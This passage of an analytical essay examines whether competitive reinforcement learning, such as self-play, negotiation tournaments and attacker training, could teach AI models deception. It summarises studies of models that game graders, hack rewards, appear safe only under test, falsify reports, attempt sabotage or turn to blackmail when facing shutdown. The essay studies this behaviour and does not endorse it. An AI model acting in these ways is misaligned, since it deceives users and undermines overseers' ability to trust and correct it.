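Guzel believes that almost every setting where people will want capable agents contains several of them. But the agents in Guzel's examples are partners: warehouse robots that have to avoid each other, drones carrying a load together, and a rescue team at sea. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can already make purchases, but an agent that pays the listed price isn't competing with another agent. Conflict is more certain in security, because criminals already try to deceive agents and will keep adapting.

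Some evidence suggests that models need specific practice. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations" in situations that a model hasn't seen. If so, training on spreadsheet tasks won't teach a model to recognise a dishonest supplier. Claude Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent wholesalers after Anthropic removed some of its adversarial training, which fits this view. But Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than a smaller model in Project Deal, and Anthropic does not attribute that to any special training in bargaining.

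Whether the released model itself has to compete during practice depends on the skill. It can learn to resist fraud by practicing against a separate attacker, but it has to compete to learn bargaining, because customers want a bargaining agent that gets them the better deal.

Demand for such an agent would come mainly from businesses. In Project Deal, Opus paid $2.45 less than the smaller model for the same item. At that rate, someone who bought three things would save $7.35 and might not notice, but a company that bought 100,000 would save $245,000. Its suppliers would then want better bargaining agents too. Once both sides had them, much of the saving would disappear, but neither could go back to a weaker agent without losing money. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it could keep developers training negotiators long after the training had stopped benefiting their customers as a group.

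A developer could meet this demand with a specialised bargaining model and leave its general-purpose model unchanged. But selling one model is simpler, and developers already merge specialised models into their main ones.

### The era of experience

A more radical possibility is that the present method of building AI, which starts with human text, will give way to another. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many things but is unlikely to take it beyond human ability in many important fields. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and to differ from current models in several ways:

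- They would learn continuously for months or years, where language models mostly deal with short, separate conversations.
- They would act in the world through software, sensors and machines as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a language student's exam marks, and not from an expert's opinion of the agent's advice.
- They would develop their own ways of planning and reasoning, which might not resemble human thought.

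The difference between judging an agent by its results and judging it by people's opinions matters most when the agent does something people don't understand. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of a move that AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators took it for a mistake, and human graders would probably have marked it down, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game.

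None of this requires an opponent. Silver and Sutton mention self-play only as a past success in games, and add that programs of that era never moved beyond closed problems with exact rewards to messier real-world ones.

Competition could still enter without anyone planning it. Silver and Sutton's suggested rewards include profit, sales and likes, as well as health and energy use. An agent that improves one person's fitness takes nothing away from anyone else. But if two shops serve the same customers, and each has an agent that learns from that shop's sales, one shop's gain will partly be the other's loss. Today's trading agents can change only in the next round of training, whereas agents that learned continuously could be in competitive training whenever they were at work. How long the effects lasted would depend partly on whether the learning changed the agents' weights or only the information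 in their context. Silver and Sutton allow for both.

They do propose a safeguard, in which users' feedback keeps adjusting the reward so that people can correct a badly chosen goal. This protects users better than it protects anyone else, because a shop owner who is happy with the sales figures might never learn that the agent lied to a supplier.

### Ineffable Intelligence and other new companies

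Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describes a system that uses no pretraining or human data and learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

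Huang and Lin's confidence rests largely on Go. They credit self-play with about 800 of the rating points that AlphaGo had when it faced Lee Sedol. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, went from about 3,700 points to more than 5,000. These are Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99, so the program with self-play would have won nearly every game against the one without it.

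Ineffable has disclosed almost nothing about whether its agents will have opponents. Sequoia Capital describes the company's mission as creating a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, and does not mention other agents. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations, and notes that Wired called Silver "cagey" about the simulations the system will train in.

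The company's recruits are more suggestive. In September 2026, Kahn reported that Wojciech Czarnecki would oversee its science team. Czarnecki specialised in multi-agent research at DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaStar and on teams of agents that played capture the flag in a 3D video game. He also worked with Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues on *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. In one of that project's games, two players each have a cube and a base. A player scores by getting both cubes to its own base, and the opponent can tag it and take a cube back. Google DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) presents the project as an answer to a weakness of AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each game.

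Junhyuk Oh, who led the reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. These appointments make it likely that someone there will try training agents together. But Silver had worked with both men before and may have hired them because he trusted them, and Czarnecki's research covered cooperation as well as competition.

Outside games, learning from scratch requires opponents less often than AlphaGo's history might suggest, because in Go an opponent is part of the task. In mathematics a proof checker is enough, and in physics an agent can learn from experiments. Huang and Lin hope that a superlearner could also rediscover language. It would need another agent to talk to, but that agent could be a partner with the same goal. The two would have no reason to arrive at English, just as cars that train only with their copies have no reason to adopt the human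 convention of stopping at red lights.

Opponents may still be useful early in training for a system with no pretraining. A language model begins reinforcement learning with enough knowledge to solve some fairly hard problems, but a system without pretraining would fail nearly all of them and get almost no reward to learn from. In a contest between two beginners, one of them usually wins and is rewarded. A developer could achieve the same thing with a long series of tasks that starts with very easy ones, but somebody would have to design it.

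If Ineffable did rely on opponents, the consequences could be more serious than with a language model. Its system would be trained entirely by reinforcement learning, as Ngo imagined in 2020, so it would not start with human habits that competition would have to replace.

Odyssey is the clearest case of a well-funded company that wants to train its agents against opponents. Verdict's *AI world model startup Odyssey lands $310m in Series B* reports that the company is valued at $1.45 billion and that Amazon is an investor. Guzel writes that almost all existing work on multi-agent world models is cooperative, and that Odyssey has been investing in competitive self-play to fill the gap. It wants to train a team inside a world model while an adversary searches for situations the team can't handle, including opponents designed to exploit its blind spots.

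Odyssey has so far published work on simulated worlds and small StarCraft battles. Neither is frontier training, although world models might one day provide the environments for it.

Several other young companies are looking for alternatives to today's language models but have not clearly committed to training agents against opponents. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is betting on continuous learning, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn reports that former colleagues of Silver's who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero left to found Reflection AI. They have experience with self-play, but that doesn't mean the company uses it.

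FutureSearch, which produces forecasts, expects Ineffable to take some time. Its median date for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80% chance that the date falls between February 2027 and June 2030. Its probabilities for the subject of the first headline result include:

| First headline result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Games or simulated environments | 33% |
| None by the end of 2028 | 23% |
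| Mathematics | 18% |
| Software agents | 10% |
| Robotics | 5% |

It gives June 2035 as the median date for a frontier model from Ineffable. These are one forecaster's estimates about a secretive company, and they don't cover how Ineffable will train the model. But if they are roughly right, Ineffable will affect frontier training before the mid-2030s mainly by persuading larger companies to copy it.

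### Why developers might hold back

Training against a learning opponent can be unstable even when both sides do exactly what they should. Suppose player A chooses a number x and player B a number y. A's reward is x times y, and B's is the negative of that. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing its number alone. If they start somewhere else, and each keeps adjusting its number in the direction that raises its own reward, the updates are

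x′ = x + ηy

y′ = y − ηx

where η is the size of the step. A little algebra gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players therefore move further from the balanced point every round. With a step size of 0.1, they would be about 145 times as far away after 1,000 rounds as when they started. If B's number were fixed at zero, A would have no reason to move.

Real training is more complicated but has the same difficulty. Guzel points out that a learner's environment changes as other agents learn, and lists stable training against a changing population of opponents as an unsolved problem. Developers can manage the instability with extra work. DeepMind built a league of opponents for AlphaStar, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red many different defenders. Instability is therefore a reason to use competition sparingly, but it doesn't prevent developers from using it.

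The return on that expense is also uncertain outside two-player zero-sum games, because beating a copy of itself does not ensure that a model will do well with strangers. A company could spend as much as OpenAI spent on GPT-Red and get a model that negotiates well mainly with itself. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* reports critics' more general objection that reinforcement learning has done best where winning is clearly defined and has struggled where the goal is ambiguous. The critics quoted no figures.

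Most of what developers sell doesn't involve beating anyone. Rane told Kantrowitz that AI companies were starting to diverge, with some focusing on coding, some on business customers and some on consumers. A customer with a team of coding agents wants them to share what they know, and computing time used for tournaments can't be used for coding. Even Guzel's ultimate goal is a team of machines that work together better than anyone thought they could.

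Competition can also teach teamwork, though. The agents that learned capture the flag became good at cooperating with teammates they had never met, including people, by playing in teams that were trying to beat each other. A developer that wants language models to work better in teams may well try this method.

The incidents of 2026 have given developers reasons for caution. But Anthropic started work on a replacement for the business training it had dropped, and OpenAI is building environments in which agents have to resist persuasive peers. Both companies seem to have concluded that models need some experience of bad actors and that the difficulty is providing it safely.

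Competition will probably grow first in security training of the kind OpenAI did with GPT-Red. OpenAI has shown that this training works at full scale, customers want models that resist attack, and the company can keep the attacker's weights separate from the product's. The case for tournaments in which a general-purpose model learns to outbargain others is weaker, because they are expensive and self-play between language models has so far produced only modest gains.

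### Whether more reinforcement learning means more competition

A proposal to slow AI down could have the side effect of increasing reinforcement learning. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. It is

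exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of ¼, its perplexity is 4. If the probability rises to ½, the perplexity falls to 2.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. One of his objections was that limits based on this measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is probably because pretraining directly improves text prediction, while reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company at the limit could stop pretraining larger models and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

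The limit would constrain a system like Ineffable's even less. A system that had never trained on human text would predict such text very badly, however capable it was in other ways.

More reinforcement learning would bring somewhat more competition even if developers kept the same mix of tasks. Suppose competition makes up 2% of reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning grows from 50% to 80% of all training compute, competition's share of the total rises from 1% to 1.6%. A large increase would require developers to devote a larger share of reinforcement learning to competition.

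Recent experience suggests that c doesn't automatically rise with R. Reinforcement learning grew quickly at Scale AI, but the environments Kantrowitz describes were practice websites, not contests. Companies may have added competition without disclosing it, but they evidently found many other uses for the extra computing power.

Two pressures could still raise c. More training uses up tasks faster, which gives developers more reason to train models against opponents, at least in subjects without an answer key. Safety training may also have to grow as fast as other training. If each larger model needs an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red or larger, competitive training will grow along with reinforcement learning, although most of it will train the attacker.

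### Signs of a shift

Developers publish little about the makeup of their training, but several developments would be good evidence that competition was growing:

- **Relative rewards.** A technical report states that a general-purpose model earned rewards for its win rate, its rank or its profit compared with other learning agents.
- **Shared weights.** A developer trains one model to play both attacker and defender, or both buyer and seller, and then releases it. This would matter more than an increase in the compute spent on separate attackers.
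- **Learning opponents for sale.** The companies that supply training environments begin to advertise leagues or simulated economies with opponents that adapt.
- **Learning on the job.** A company lets its commercial agents update their weights from sales or profit while they deal with other companies' agents.
- **Ineffable's first result.** An agent that became generally capable by playing against others would encourage imitation. A new theorem would do more for the case that learning from scratch can manage without opponents.

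Job advertisements may give the earliest warning, because companies have to recruit before they can build. But they are useful only if they describe the work, since an advertisement for multi-agent researchers could be for training agents in teams or in tournaments. Official disclosure may come much later, as it did with OpenAI's team training.

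## How much competition would be enough

Competition would give a released model social vices only if it outweighed whatever the rest of training teaches. A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates what that depends on.

Suppose a fraction f of training episodes is competitive, and take a trait such as willingness to deceive. In competitive episodes, attempts that show the trait earn an average of a more reward than attempts that don't. In all other episodes they earn b less. The trait gains ground if

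f × a > (1 − f) × b

Say that deception adds 0.5 to the average reward in competitive episodes and costs 0.01 elsewhere. If 2% of episodes are competitive, the two sides are 0.0100 and 0.0098, so deception spreads. If 1% are, they are 0.0050 and 0.0099, and it declines. The break-even share is b / (a + b), which gives:

| Average penalty elsewhere (b) | Break-even share if a = 0.5 | Break-even share if a = 0.1 |
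|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 50% |

So no single percentage of competition is safe. The penalty for dishonesty could be very small, because in some tasks, such as proving a theorem, a model has nobody to deceive. Developers can raise the penalty by catching dishonesty more often in ordinary work.

The penalty also shrinks when ordinary tasks no longer provide a training signal, as happens under GRPO once the model has mastered them. If that happened in half of the ordinary episodes and b fell to 0.005, a 1% share would be just enough (0.00500 against 0.00495). Matches between equal opponents seldom lose their training signal this way, because each side wins about half the time.

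The model leaves out two important possibilities. First, an AI may learn to deceive only in games. Deception would then not reduce its reward in other training, so even a tiny share of competition would reinforce the habit, but users might never see it. Second, later training may remove the trait. A developer that finishes with months of honesty training could safely include more competition than one that puts its tournaments last.

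### How selection changes a trait

The threshold has a formal basis in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes reinforcement learning. For a trait that anyone can recognise from the model's answers, it is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

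where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The reward doesn't have to mention the trait. If answers that show it also tend to score well for some other reason, the trait spreads anyway, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

If a trait is either present or absent, and a fraction q of answers show it, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference in average ω between answers with and without the trait. If the trait is equally common in both kinds of episode, and each step changes probabilities in proportion to reward, that difference is proportional to f × a − (1 − f) × b, which gives the threshold above. Because of the factor q(1 − q), a trait the model never shows cannot spread, however much reward it would bring,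 and a trait in half of all answers changes about 25 times as fast as one in 1% of them.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question. Afterwards, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed its answer.

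Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints in training, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. The behaviour therefore rose sharply between 25% and 50% instead of growing in proportion to the hints' accuracy. If competition works similarly, a developer that sees no harm when a certain share of training is competitive can't assume that twice that share will be safe. The tipping point would be different for a stronger model, though, because a model that is good at arithmetic gains less from hints. The equation also accounts only for changes between two versions of a model and does not forecast where training will lead.

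*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo's Teun van der Weij developed it with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

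The more varied the training environments, the less a trick that works in only one of them adds to the average reward. Suppose there are ten equally common environments. A trick that adds 0.5 to the reward in one of them adds an average of 0.05 per episode, while a general habit of reward-seeking that adds 0.02 in every environment adds only 0.02. With 100 environments, the trick's average falls to 0.005, less than the general habit adds. Frontier training is extremely varied, so a few negotiation games might do little to create a separate preference for deceit. They could still be one more place where the model learns to do whatever scores well.

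### Whether the behaviour spreads

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simulated audiences' reactions to sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. One training method used only the messages that the audience preferred, and a second also taught the model to predict what each audience member thought of each message. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training with the second method.

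| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The paper's headline comparison for sales slightly overstates the trade-off, because it pairs the win-rate gain from one training method with the increase in misrepresentation from the other. The first method raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms, and the second raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The sales skill carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

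The harms were less consistent when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. On average, misrepresentation still increased by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

All of the training was about winning over an audience, so these results don't show how much competition is enough, or what would happen if only 2% of the training were competitive. El and Zou also tested for misconduct only on the tasks used in training, and a model that exaggerates in advertisements may still be honest when it reports on its own code.

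Experiments with actual opponents have mostly studied other questions. SPIRAL and GameSmith tested whether games improve reasoning, and DeepMind's debate researchers left how debate training affects deception in other settings to future work. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) examined training runs in Diplomacy, where negotiating models often have reason to lie. It found changes such as role-playing, switching languages and degenerate output, but these were changes in behavior within the game.

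The best evidence that a small share of training can change a model broadly comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026), which compared two OpenAI models trained with equal compute. One received only standard reinforcement learning. For the other, 5% of the data consisted of realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and similar traits. This second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

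In a narrower test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. A small part of training can therefore affect behaviour far outside its subject.

Training with 5% competition wouldn't necessarily make a model deceitful. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits directly, so *a* was probably large, and ordinary training may have done little to penalise honesty. A competitive game rewards deception only when it helps a model win, and the developer's other training may punish it. The conversations in the study were also realistic, so a model can't as easily treat them as just a game.

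A recent Anthropic experiment suggests that models distinguish graded tasks from other situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on other graded tasks too. But it was no worse than the regular model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things only when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

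Other experiments have found wider damage. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes earlier work at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious people. That model had first learned about cheating from documents written for the experiment. Varied safety training was one of the measures that reduced this behavior. The paper itself found no such extreme results in models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

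How closely the competition resembles the model's later work may therefore matter as much as the share of training it takes up. A model could easily learn to bluff only in poker, but it would be harder for it to learn to bluff in simulated email negotiations without also bluffing in real ones for customers. The two cases from released models fit this view, though neither is conclusive. OpenAI believes that habits from cooperative training spread to other episodes, and Anthropic linked some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty to training in business skills and adversarial settings.

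In a direct test, researchers would train copies of one model with the same compute but with competition in 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of episodes. They would then measure deception in ordinary work, apply the usual safety training, and measure it again. Repeating this with poker and with business negotiations would separate the effect of the amount of competition from the effect of the setting.

### Vices without an opponent

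Models can also learn to deceive by gaming a grader, in which case the amount of competition may matter less than it seems. Deception then earns more reward in ordinary episodes too, so b in the threshold model is negative and the trait spreads even if f is zero.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. The method works like this:

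1. The researchers write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, stating that the grader prefers one style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. They ask both copies to write code, and compare how often each uses the first style.

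The grader gap is the difference between how often the two copies use that style. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The reversal matters because a single set of documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it often.

The gap tended to grow as o3's training went on, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Neither test involved a rival. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had little effect on its honesty in the early version and a large effect in the late version.

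A smaller replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training therefore does not always increase reward-seeking. The effect may depend on how long the training lasts, how varied it is or how easy the graders are to fool.

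There is other evidence that models learn dishonesty without opponents. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, or to overstate how correct their answers were. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer watching only the scores would not have noticed the problem. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases much of his case for a high risk of AI takeover on this problem. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, add that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly.

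This is a strong objection to treating low competition as reassuring. A developer could avoid every kind of tournament and still release a model that lies to get a good score. But a grader usually can't be threatened, betrayed or drawn into a cartel, so learning to satisfy one gives a model little practice in exploiting a partner's trust or intimidating a rival. The amount of competition still matters for those vices, probably more so if the model is already a reward-seeker, since such a model would look for whatever wins a negotiation.

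### What human text supplies first

Another objection is that pretraining may settle a model's tendencies before any competition begins, because human writing depicts both con artists and people who keep their word even when it hurts them. Reinforcement learning then starts from those tendencies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how this can produce "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the tendencies that start out stronger are reinforced more.

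Because of the factor q in the Price equation, the same amount of competition could transform one model and leave another unchanged, depending on how each behaves at the start. Suppose a training run includes 10,000 competitive attempts. If the model initially bluffs in 1% of them, training has about 100 bluffs to reinforce. If it initially bluffs once in a million attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that it bluffs even once during the run.

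Text can move this starting point in either direction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary Anthropic study, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. Some documents made the models cheat more, and others made them cheat less. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes a later experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues had models read explanations of their intended values before fine-tuning. The rate at which the models turned to blackmail, espionage or similar acts when facing shutdown fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the researchers did not test whether this restraint survives reinforcement learning, and a reward for winning could weaken it.

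Training on human text makes it harder to tell whether competition created a vice. Today's models can already bluff, so a little competition might be enough to make a rare behaviour common. A model with no such tendency would need many more attempts to discover bluffing. Developers can measure this existing tendency before adding competition by having the model negotiate a few thousand times and counting its lies.
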